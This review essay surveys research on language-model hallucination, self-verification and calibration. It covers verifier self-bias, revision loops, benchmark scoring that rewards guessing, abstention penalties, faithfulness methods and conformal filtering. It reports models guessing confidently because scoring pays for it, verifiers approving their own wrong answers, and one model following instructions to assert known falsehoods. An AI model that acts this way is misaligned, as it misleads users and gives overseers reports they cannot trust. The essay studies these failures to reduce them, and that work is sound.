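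Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' errors, its odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 gives an acceptance rate of about 78% for its own errors, and multiplying by 8.5 gives about 93%. Part of this gap may come from a general preference for familiar answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models also favoured their own correct answers, but the preference was about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. The experiment does not show whether shared gaps in perception, the style of the answers or something else caused the difference.

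One remedy is to hide the draft, as Chain-of-Verification does, and have the model solve the question again. Jin and colleagues tried this on answers they knew to be wrong. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Of the 1,503 new answers they scored against reference answers, only 125 (8.3%) were correct. The models tended to misread the image in the same way each time, so seeing the draft was not the main problem.

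The verifiers did use the image to some extent. When Jin and colleagues replaced it with a similar one, the models withdrew some acceptances but kept 66.4% of the false ones and 70.4% of the correct ones. Some acceptances should survive, because a similar image may show the same disease. But a verifier that relied on the right details would have withdrawn a much larger share of its correct acceptances than of its false ones. In a separate test, marking the relevant region or cropping the image to it brought no clear improvement.

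In a revision loop, these errors left most wrong answers uncorrected. For five rounds, the generator received the verifier's verdict and explanation and answered again. Depending on the question set, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the verifier. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of these initially wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The prompt for each new attempt asked for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, which may have encouraged the generator to change answers that were already right.

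These rates should not be assumed to hold for other systems. The models had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and in a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on ordinary ones. Most language models also read a line of text more easily than they find a faint mark on a scan. The more widely relevant result is that models often repeat an error when they attempt the same task again.

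### Turning an answer into a test

Jin and colleagues' repair, MirageCheck, gives the verifier a smaller task than solving the question again. It applies only to answers that the verifier has accepted. Suppose the accepted answer places a shadow in the left lung:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer, and this time says the right lung.
2. In a step called Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side is the shadow?"
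3. In Measure, a fresh prompt contains the image and this question but neither answer. The model records what it sees.
4. In Bind, the model compares the recorded observation with the two answers, in random order and without knowing which came first. If the observation supports the rival answer, the system withdraws its acceptance.

The rival answer only shows which detail could prove the first answer wrong, and does not count as a vote against it. In the third step, the model examines the image without seeing either answer. When it could see them, false acceptance rose by about 3 points.

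| Result | Ordinary self-check | MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted in a single check | 71.0% | 39.5% |
| Initially wrong answers accepted at least once in five rounds | 87.7% | 42.7% |
| Accuracy before the loop | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Accuracy after five rounds | 38.6% | 41.3% |

The repair stopped the loop from doing harm but corrected almost nothing on balance. It also raised the share of correct answers that the verifier rejected, from 14.8% to 31.4% on one question set. Withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random gave worse results, so MirageCheck did more than make the verifier stricter, but on the hardest set the verifier remained close to chance.

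MirageCheck used about nine model calls per answer. In a separate comparison, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks still accepted far more wrong answers than MirageCheck did, so the extra calls do not explain the improvement. Because all the calls used the same model and image, this is further evidence against the strict form of the no-new-information argument, although the small gain in the loop is consistent with a more cautious form.

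A text system could use the same idea by prompting the model for the Saturday opening hours without showing it the draft, rather than prompting it to check whether "10 to 3" is correct. If the prompt contains both leaflets, the question may draw attention to the conflict between them.

### Stronger models and repeated criticism

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, argues that as models improve, their remaining errors become harder to see, rather than the models becoming better at correcting themselves. Li asked three older models to correct their wrong answers to 500 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate, got 94.0% of the problems right at first and corrected 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while Claude 3 Haiku got 70.4% right and corrected 29.1%.

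Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. GPT-3.5 often made calculation errors, which another attempt may fix, while DeepSeek more often misunderstood the problem. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so its true correction rate could well be as high as the others'. The models also classified their own errors, which is an odd method in a study of whether they can recognise them.

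In Stav and colleagues' results for newer models, the paradox holds on some tasks but not others. On reasoning tasks with open answers, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate of the five models and corrected the smallest share of its initial errors, about 9% against 14% to 24% for the others. But it corrected 25% on multiple-choice versions, close to the highest rate, and every error on the logic puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had less to gain in total, since it began with fewer errors and may already have corrected some while reasoning.

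Li's test also contained only wrong answers. A real loop reviews correct answers too, and a strong model produces more of them that revision could make wrong. In *The self-critique paradox* (2025), the training-data company Snorkel AI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini through five rounds of criticism and revision on 50 visual reasoning tasks. On tasks where the models began with at least 75% accuracy, Claude fell from 98.1% to 56.9% and o4-mini from 94.2% to 78.4%. In one case, the critic changed a correct "yes" to "no" because of a two-pixel difference that did not exist.

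On tasks where the models started below 35%, accuracy rose from zero to 60% for Claude and to 20% for o4-mini. Snorkel AI concludes that systems should use criticism only on hard tasks. But the improvements came from three tasks for Claude and one for o4-mini. Grouping tasks by their first score also exaggerates both the gains on hard tasks and the losses on easy ones, because a score of zero cannot fall and a score near 100% can barely rise.

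A fall of 41 points is probably too large to be explained by the grouping alone. Still, Snorkel AI describes no comparison in which the models answered again without criticism, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall the critic caused. Snorkel AI's advice is also hard to follow, since there is seldom a way to tell in advance which answers are right. It is a separate question whether revision does similar damage when the critic has a document to consult.

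### What counts as outside evidence

A document is outside evidence only if the generator did not have it. In grounded generation, the verifier often rereads passages already in the generator's prompt. Rereading them can catch a misreading, such as the claim about dogs, but finding out that the leaflet is out of date takes a new search.

Huang and colleagues count calculators and programs as external feedback, yet the result of a sum follows entirely from the numbers in the prompt, so by the equation above it adds no information. A calculator helps because it is reliable where a model's own arithmetic may not be. The sceptics therefore count reliable methods as well as new facts as outside evidence, but the no-new-information argument explains only the need for new facts.

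A checking program is also only as good as the test the model writes into it. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that models wrote to check the work of AI agents. In one task, the program had to confirm that an agent had changed a person's location but not their name or email. GPT-5.6 Sol's program could not read the profile and rejected all six correct cases. Claude Opus 4.8's program accepted all six but also accepted 12 of 18 incorrect cases, because it did not check the name and email properly. Kimi K3's program accepted two of the 18 incorrect cases. One task is not enough to rank the models, but it shows that recent models' checks can fail even when they run as ordinary code.

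Evidence also has to affect the verdict. In another of Jin and colleagues' experiments, small verifier models judged whether a marked area lay left or right of an image's midpoint, or above or below it. They gave the correct verdict in 48% of attempts with the image alone and in 57% when the prompt also stated the coordinate that settled the question. A true but irrelevant coordinate did not help. Even with the relevant coordinate, the models failed in more than four attempts out of ten. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) draws the related conclusion that a small model that cannot improve an answer even with access to the correct one will not improve it alone.

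A second model has different weights, so it may know something the generator does not, although the two can make the same mistakes. A person can also supply outside evidence. For example, a museum employee who knows the winter hours can correct the 10 o'clock opening time. A visitor who only asks "Are you sure?" provides almost no information about the hours, and the assistant may respond by changing a correct answer.

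## The case for training the model instead

The arguments so far concern how best to catch a given generator's errors. A third group of researchers traces those errors to how developers train and test models. If training rewarded the lighthouse assistant for guessing about parking and for relying on its memory over the leaflet, a revision loop may correct one draft, but the same faults will turn up in the next. These researchers would instead train the generator to write "The leaflet does not mention parking" the first time.

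### Why guessing pays

The bound on generation errors explains how hallucinations arise when a model first learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues also ask why hallucinations survive later training meant to remove them, and attribute this to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none. Guessing therefore raises the expected score however small p is, even if it is 1 in 365, as for an unknown birthday. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that abstains when unsure.

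Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale, and its instructions suggest that saying "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with hallucinated details. Even with retrieval, a guess still scores higher than an abstention when the search returns nothing useful. That fits the test on thin financial records, where models almost never asked the user a question, although the test cannot show that scoring was the cause.

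Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering is then worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t. With this penalty, answering therefore raises the expected score exactly when the model's confidence is above the stated threshold.

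For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because answering scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The rewards for the critic in CRITIC-R1 set its 68% threshold in the same way.

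Some national exams also deduct points for wrong answers and tell candidates so beforehand. Researchers had used similar penalties to study hallucination in models, but mostly without stating them in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, so that one model can score best at every threshold by adjusting its caution. If the penalty were hidden, a model could win partly because its usual level of caution happened to suit that penalty. They also want the penalty in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

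### Where the penalty runs into difficulty

The calculation assumes one question with one answer, but the lighthouse assistant's first draft made seven claims. If each had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole answer would be free of errors only about 70% of the time. Under a 75% threshold, the assistant should refuse to answer, although leaving out its least certain claim would serve the visitor better. Kalai and colleagues accept that longer answers need to be judged by degree of error. In practice, that means scoring each claim, which requires the same splitting and checking as a revision loop.

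The penalty's effect also depends on the grader. Language models grade four of the ten benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. If a grader passes 20% of wrong answers and never fails a right one, a model facing a penalty of 3 does best to answer whenever it is more than about 69% sure, rather than the 75% that would apply with a perfect grader. If developers use the same grader in training, the model can also learn which wrong answers get through, so training still needs a good verifier.

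Developers must also decide whether to reward answers for being true or for being supported by the source, because a scoring rule can discourage guessing under either standard.

### What abstaining costs

The obvious worry is that a model trained to abstain will refuse questions it could have answered. Some evidence comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on which Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. The last two rows apply their scoring rule to the results:

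| Result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

The older o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini when wrong answers carry no penalty, but lower once each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. If both models could answer the same questions correctly, the newer model's abstentions would have lost two right answers per hundred questions and avoided 49 wrong ones, which is a very good trade. But if gpt-5-thinking-mini could answer more questions correctly than o4-mini, its abstentions may have lost many more than two right answers per hundred.

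It also still answered too often. Its answers were right only 46% of the time, so under a threshold of 50% it would have scored better by refusing every question. Neither model had been told of a penalty, so the test does not show how well they would have adjusted to one.

A reward can also ask for a number instead of silence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

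c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to judge stated probabilities. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is greatest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p, and it then equals p². A model that is 60% likely to be right averages 0.36 if it says 60%, but only 0.20 if it says 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It cannot gain by choosing an answer that has no chance of being right and accurately reporting a confidence of zero.

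Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, while ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing a similar change in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it had learned to predict text and less so after reinforcement learning. This is some of the better evidence that later training can cause overconfidence, and so that different training could reduce it. However, RLCR does not teach a model to withhold anything, so the visitor would still read that parking is free, with a low confidence score beside the claim.

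### Turning up the source

Rewards for doubt do little about a generator that has the right passage and still answers from memory. The best-known early remedy, context-aware decoding, leaves the weights alone and changes how the system picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues introduced it in 2023, in *Trusting Your Evidence*. The model predicts the next word twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. Each possible word w then gets the score

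(1 + α) log P(w | source, question) − α log P(w | question)

and the system converts the scores back into probabilities. Both predictions also take in the answer written so far. The developer chooses α. At 0, the method changes nothing, and higher values give more weight to whatever the source made more likely.

Suppose the assistant has this year's leaflet, which gives an 11 o'clock opening, but learned the old time of 10 o'clock in training. To keep the sum short, suppose that "11" and "10" are the only possible next words. With α = 1, the formula amounts to squaring the first probability and dividing by the second:

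| Next word | With leaflet | Without leaflet | Squared and divided | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16/0.1 = 1.6 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 | 20% |

The leaflet raised the probability of "11" from 10% to 40%, which was not enough to make it the top choice. In the contrast, that rise counts as evidence and puts "11" well ahead.

The method works less well when memory and source already agree. If "11" had a probability of 0.9 with the leaflet and 0.95 without it, the same calculation would lower it to 0.81, because the leaflet had slightly reduced the model's confidence. Later versions such as AdaCAD (2025) use a smaller α when the two predictions are close. The method also needs a second prediction for every word and access to the model's probabilities, which users of a commercial model may not have.

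*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) argues that this correction comes too late, because the model may already have overridden the source in its internal layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each one, an attention step gathers information from elsewhere in the prompt, and a feed-forward step, which researchers think stores many learned facts, adds information of its own. A technique called the logit lens converts the state of a middle layer into word predictions, as if the model had stopped there.

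Ma and colleagues used the logit lens on 500 questions where the source conflicted with the model's memory. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer. In 154 of these cases it dropped from first place in the later layers, and in 128 it stayed first until the last layer. Ma and colleagues attribute this to feed-forward steps overwriting the evidence with memory, which they call parametric suppression.

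CoRect tries to undo the overwriting while the model writes:

1. It runs the model with the full prompt and again with only the instructions, and looks for words that the full prompt made more likely across the last several layers.
2. Among these, it favours words that appear in the source and to which the model's attention points. The best becomes the target word.
3. It finds every layer whose feed-forward step lowers the target's score.
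4. It adds a correction to those layers that cancels the reduction.

If u is what the feed-forward step adds and w is the direction in the model's internal space that stands for the target word, a layer opposes the target when u·w is negative. The correction is

−α (u·w / |w|²) w

For a layer with u·w = −2, setting α to 1 brings its effect on the target to 0. Setting α to 1.5 brings it to +1, so the layer now promotes the word.

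Older editing methods such as ROME need the right answer as an input. CoRect estimates the target from the prompt, and it still found over 70% of the layers that ROME identified as critical. Ma and colleagues report that CoRect consistently improved faithfulness in question answering and summarisation.

The count of 282 is less decisive than it looks because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, some changes of rank may be legitimate reasoning. A model could rank a word from the source highly in a middle layer, then correctly drop it because the word answers a different question. To know how often CoRect's correction would do harm, one would also need to count the cases where a wrong word ranks first in a middle layer and later layers correctly lower its rank.

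### Training for faithfulness, and false sources

Other methods change the weights, so that the model needs no special handling when it writes. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, use preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses. Each source contradicts something the model has learned. One response, f, follows the source, and the other, s, stubbornly repeats the learned fact. Training reduces the loss

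−log σ( β [ log (P(f)/P₀(f)) − log (P(s)/P₀(s)) ] )

P₀ is the probability the original model gave a response, and P is the probability the model in training gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in P relative to P₀. The loss falls as the faithful response gains probability relative to the stubborn one. Training requires no written rule for faithfulness, but the model learns only from the kinds of conflict in the pairs.

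CANOE, from Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), uses reinforcement learning on synthetic questions with short answers, which a simple program can check without human labels. Longer answers are harder to check by rule, so CANOE replaces the source with the model's own long answer and tests whether the model can still get the short answer from it. If it can, the long answer kept the fact needed. This check alone would not catch additions. For a question about winter hours, the long answer "Winter hours are 11 to 3, and parking is free" would pass even if the source didn't mention parking.

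*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wu and Han, 2025) examines a more radical approach, which puts the documents into the model's weights. For each document, the model writes several paraphrases and a set of questions and answers, and the system uses this material to train an adapter, a small add-on to the weights. When a user asks a question, the system finds the relevant documents, adds up their adapters and attaches the sum to the model. The source is then in the weights, as the model's learned knowledge is, so one might expect the two to have more equal influence on the answer.

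According to Tang and colleagues, adapters beat ordinary prompts in earlier studies partly because the scoring penalised long answers. In one of their examples, a correct short answer scored 1 and a correct detailed one scored 0.33. When they counted any response that contained the right answer as correct, adapters alone did not consistently beat ordinary prompts, and using adapters and the text together worked best. Adapters made models more faithful to the source when it conflicted with their memory, and less easily distracted by irrelevant passages. But adapters lose fine detail, and they did much worse than ordinary prompts at combining facts from several passages. For a museum that changes its leaflet every year, training a new adapter each time is also much more work than replacing a file.

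An objection to all of these methods is that a model trained to follow its source will also follow a false one. If the prompt in the decoding example contained last year's leaflet, and the model had learned the new hours from the museum's website, the same arithmetic would raise the probability of the wrong time from 40% to 80%. In preference training, the problem comes from the examples. Developers can tell whether an answer came from the source or from the model's memory only when the two disagree, so they often alter a true fact in the source and reward the model for repeating the altered version.

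This suits the lawyer summarising a contract, but it helps the visitor only if the leaflet is right, and training on the leaflet alone cannot show whether it is. Rewarding wording that names the source, such as "Last year's leaflet gives 10 o'clock", partly solves this. Such wording stays true even if the hours have changed, and it shows the reader what to check. The measured rates at which models give up correct knowledge for a false source vary a good deal.

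Obeying a prompt can make a model less honest in other ways. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its recent predecessors to follow instructions to assert things it knew were false, when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. Those instructions came from a developer, not from retrieved documents, but in both cases the model followed text in the prompt over what it had learned.

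### What the laboratories report

The clearest gains are on tests where the source is missing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test in which it removed the images from questions about charts. The only right response was to say that there was no image, and no verifier was involved. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test with a broken search tool. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

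These results are directly relevant to grounded generation, because the assistant should admit that it has no evidence about parking. But they involve an unusually easy judgement. An image is either there or not, whereas a leaflet may be present and relevant but not mention the one point in question.

OpenAI has reported fewer factual errors with almost every release. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the company says GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine and law, and 37.3% fewer on difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports 62% fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Luna, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. These percentages don't show how many errors the earlier models made, and the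 number of false claims can fall simply because answers get shorter.

Some of OpenAI's internal tests give actual rates. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed figures for that model, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that the company changed them within hours. The figures for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, come from Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026).

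| Internal OpenAI test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, as first posted | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% |
| Hallucination, after the first change | GPT-5.6 Sol: 9.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 2% |
| Factual errors at low reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra: 53.6% | GPT-6.1 Terra: 16.7% |

OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance, and it later changed the hallucination figures again. Astra was ahead of Sol in both versions, by a factor of about three in one and almost five in the other, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Terra's rates are much higher than Astra's, but they may not be comparable, because nothing suggests that the two tests used the same questions.

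The system card also uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake, especially when it did little reasoning. Using flagged conversations is a sensible way to find hard cases, but it favours newer models. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's, another model of equal quality would probably do better, because the test includes questions Sol is known to have got wrong. OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher on these conversations than in ordinary use.

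None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rewarding abstention or faithfulness. Each new model also differs from the last in its data, size and reasoning, so a lower error rate may mean that it knows more rather than that it guesses less. Access to evidence made a large difference even for models with newer training. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 period, shows rates between 1.0% and 5.7% on a set of biographies for five models that could search the web. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, an OpenAI chart from the same period, shows rates between 3.7% and 37.7% for seven models, including those five, without search.

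Anthropic's figures separate guessing from knowledge more clearly because they count abstentions. On factual questions without search, the newer Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. This is roughly what one would expect from the scoring argument for answers near the threshold.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports how an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, did on a deliberately hard set of questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. The model answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions and got 12.1% wrong, the lowest error rate of the models compared. If the other 32.7% were right, about 27% of the answers it gave were still wrong, and a user could not have told which.

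## The case for reporting the remaining doubt

The revised lighthouse answer passed every check but still gave the wrong opening time. A fourth group of researchers expects some errors to survive any training or checking, so they argue that a system should estimate how likely each claim is to be wrong and give users that estimate with the answer.

A verdict of "accept" or "reject" hides most of this information. If a verifier accepts every claim that scores above 0.5, a claim at 0.51 looks the same to the user as one at 0.99. Users also differ in how much risk they can accept. Suppose a visitor could confirm a lighthouse's hours with a three-minute phone call, and a wrong opening time would mean an hour's wait. The call saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 3/60, or 5%. Someone who lives next door would not bother to call. No single threshold suits both, but an honest estimate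 of the chance of error lets each decide whether to call.

### Why a detector needs examples of errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a program can learn to detect hallucinations at all. In their model, K is the set of correct statements. The detector has a list of candidate sets that includes K, but it isn't told which one is K. It receives correct statements one at a time, and after each one it guesses whether the language model's possible outputs include anything outside K. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are always right.

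They proved that a detector that sees only correct statements can succeed if and only if it could also work out which candidate is K, which it cannot do for most collections of candidates. Correct statements can rule out a candidate that omits part of the truth, but never one that contains the whole truth and some falsehoods.

For example, suppose a model generates the claim that a lighthouse is open every day from day 1 onward, without end. The true list of open days might be any finite list, or it might be every day. The detector receives the statement "open on day 1" repeatedly. If that is the only open day, the model is hallucinating, so a successful detector must eventually raise the alarm. Then "open on day 2" appears, and both statements repeat until the detector has to raise the alarm again. If a new day is added after each alarm forever, every day is open, so the model's claim was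 true and the detector raised false alarms without end.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with sets of multiples (of 2, of 3 and so on). A detector could solve that case, because the smallest number it has seen eventually identifies the true set, but the theorem does not depend on this example.

Labelled errors make detection possible for any list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector only has to check whether the model could produce any of the statements labelled false. It flags a hallucinating model after a finite time, once one of the model's false statements appears among the labelled examples, and it never flags a model that doesn't hallucinate.

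Neither result settles how well a particular system will do on a particular document. The impossibility result concerns a single detector that must work whatever the truth is and must judge everything the model could ever output, with no prompt or source. A verifier with the lighthouse leaflet only has to compare one claim with a short text, and it has often learned from labelled errors too, as MiniCheck did. Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection is harder in practice than in their model, which allows unlimited computation and perfectly clean data. That is reasonable for a detector with no reference text, but a verifier that has the source is doing a different task.

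The positive result is just as far from practice. It sets no limit on how long the detector takes to reach its final guess, and the detector has no signal that its latest guess is final. The result also doesn't show how many labelled errors a detector needs, or what happens when some labels are wrong. Its practical lesson is that a developer who wants to estimate doubt should collect labelled mistakes as well as correct text.

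### Calibration on ten claims

An estimate of doubt is useful only if it matches the facts. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove correct. Suppose three systems judge the same ten claims, six of which are correct. Four of the correct claims are in the first group of five, and two are in the second:

| System | Confidence in first five (4 correct) | Confidence in other five (2 correct) | Calibrated? | AUROC |
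|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | Yes | 0.71 |
| B | 60% | 60% | Yes | 0.50 |
| C | 99% | 90% | No | 0.71 |

System B is perfectly calibrated, because six of its ten claims are correct, but its confidence scores don't help a reader choose which claims to check. AUROC measures how well scores do this, as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim gets a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

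System C ranks the claims as well as A does but is far too confident. A developer can correct its scores using labelled claims. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases as the score rises. For system C, it would turn 99% into 80% and 90% into 40%. No such function can help B, because B gave every claim the same score. Ten claims would be far too few to measure calibration in practice, since one more error in a group of five changes the group's accuracy by 20 points.

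### Where the estimates come from

The simplest method is to prompt the model for its confidence in each claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared several ways of doing this with open models. Asking for a numerical score worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging five responses helped. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before scoring reliably gave better scores. Training can also improve stated confidence, as the RLCR reward did.

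A developer can instead use the probabilities the generator assigned to its own words. If the model wrote "10" with a probability of 0.55 and "11" had a probability of 0.40, the opening time is worth checking. An average over the whole answer can hide how close the two were, because most of the other words had probabilities near 1.

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of an answer changes when the model answers the same question several times. The system groups the answers by meaning, so "opens at eleven" and "from 11 a.m." count as one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

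SE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If six of ten answers give 11 o'clock and four give 10 o'clock, the entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4), or about 0.67 with natural logarithms. If all ten agree, it is 0. SelfCheckGPT also relies on how well sampled answers agree.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Developers run the model on statements labelled true or false and train the probe to tell the true ones from the false. Karbasi and colleagues cite an early probe by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) as an example of what labelled errors can add. It did much better than methods based on output probabilities. Probes need access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model seldom have.

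A verifier's support score differs from all of these because it depends on the claim and the passage, not on the generator's confidence. It can also take little computation. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another, matched or beat the confidence scores of much larger language models on biographies. One used less than a hundredth of the computation.

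### Conformal factuality

A score still has to be turned into a decision about what the user sees. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose a threshold that limits how often an answer contains an error. Suppose a museum has 99 past answers and will allow errors in 10% of new ones:

1. Split each of the 99 answers into claims and give every claim a score, using any of the signals above.
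2. Have people label each claim correct or wrong.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim. This is the answer's cut-off, because deleting every claim at or below it leaves only correct claims. An answer without errors gets a cut-off below all possible scores.
4. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of answers, α is the error allowance and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or position 90.
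5. In each new answer, delete every claim that does not score above this threshold.

The proof assumes that the new answer comes from the same process as the other 99 and that no two cut-offs are equal. The new answer's cut-off, which nobody can see, is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, so all the wrong claims are deleted. At least 90% of new answers will therefore contain no wrong claims.

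Suppose the threshold comes out at 0.88, and the first lighthouse draft gets these scores:

| Claim | Score | Correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no lift | 0.97 | Yes | Kept |
| Opens at weekends in winter | 0.95 | Yes | Kept |
| Winter hours are 10 to 3 | 0.92 | No | Kept |
| Adults pay £6 | 0.85 | Yes | Deleted |
| Children under five go free | 0.80 | Yes | Deleted |
| Parking is free | 0.55 | No | Deleted |
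| Dogs are welcome | 0.30 | No | Deleted |

This draft is one of the failures the guarantee allows. The wrong hours stay in because they match last year's leaflet, and the visitor loses both correct prices. The guarantee limits the share of answers that contain any error, so a failed answer may contain any number of them. It also applies on average over all questions, so answers about opening hours could fail far more than 10% of the time if answers about other subjects failed less often.

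Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers that GPT-4 wrote without documents. Their better score came from sampling five more answers and counting how many repeated each claim. On biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from under a third to about 80%, while about half of the claims were kept. On Natural Questions, it rose from 78% to 93%. They had only 50 labelled answers in each set. When they repeatedly split these in half at random and used one half to set the threshold, the share of answers with no false claims varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. A museum that sets its threshold once could therefore get noticeably more answers with false claims than it expected.

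The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, because the threshold would rise until it removed enough claims. The method therefore adds no evidence about any claim. A better score keeps more of the correct claims but does not make the guarantee stronger.

An answer with every claim deleted also counts as free of errors. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters in an agentic system built on GPT-6 Luna, which could search up to three times before answering. The table shows what would happen to 100 questions from Natural Questions, calculated from their averages:

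| Target | All remaining claims supported | At least one unsupported claim | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 |

The 80% target looks like a good tradeoff because it halves the number of bad answers and loses only three good ones, although it also removes 37% of the claims. At 95%, the filter meets its target mainly by returning nothing. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was easier, and about half of the answers still had some content at the 95% target.

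Each threshold came from only 30 labelled answers. At the 95% target, the formula gives position 30 out of 30, so the worst answer alone sets the threshold. More labelled answers would make the threshold less dependent on one bad answer. The score is also crude. It multiplies the similarity between the search query and a passage by the similarity between the passage and the claim, and a claim with the wrong opening time can be very similar to a passage with the right one.

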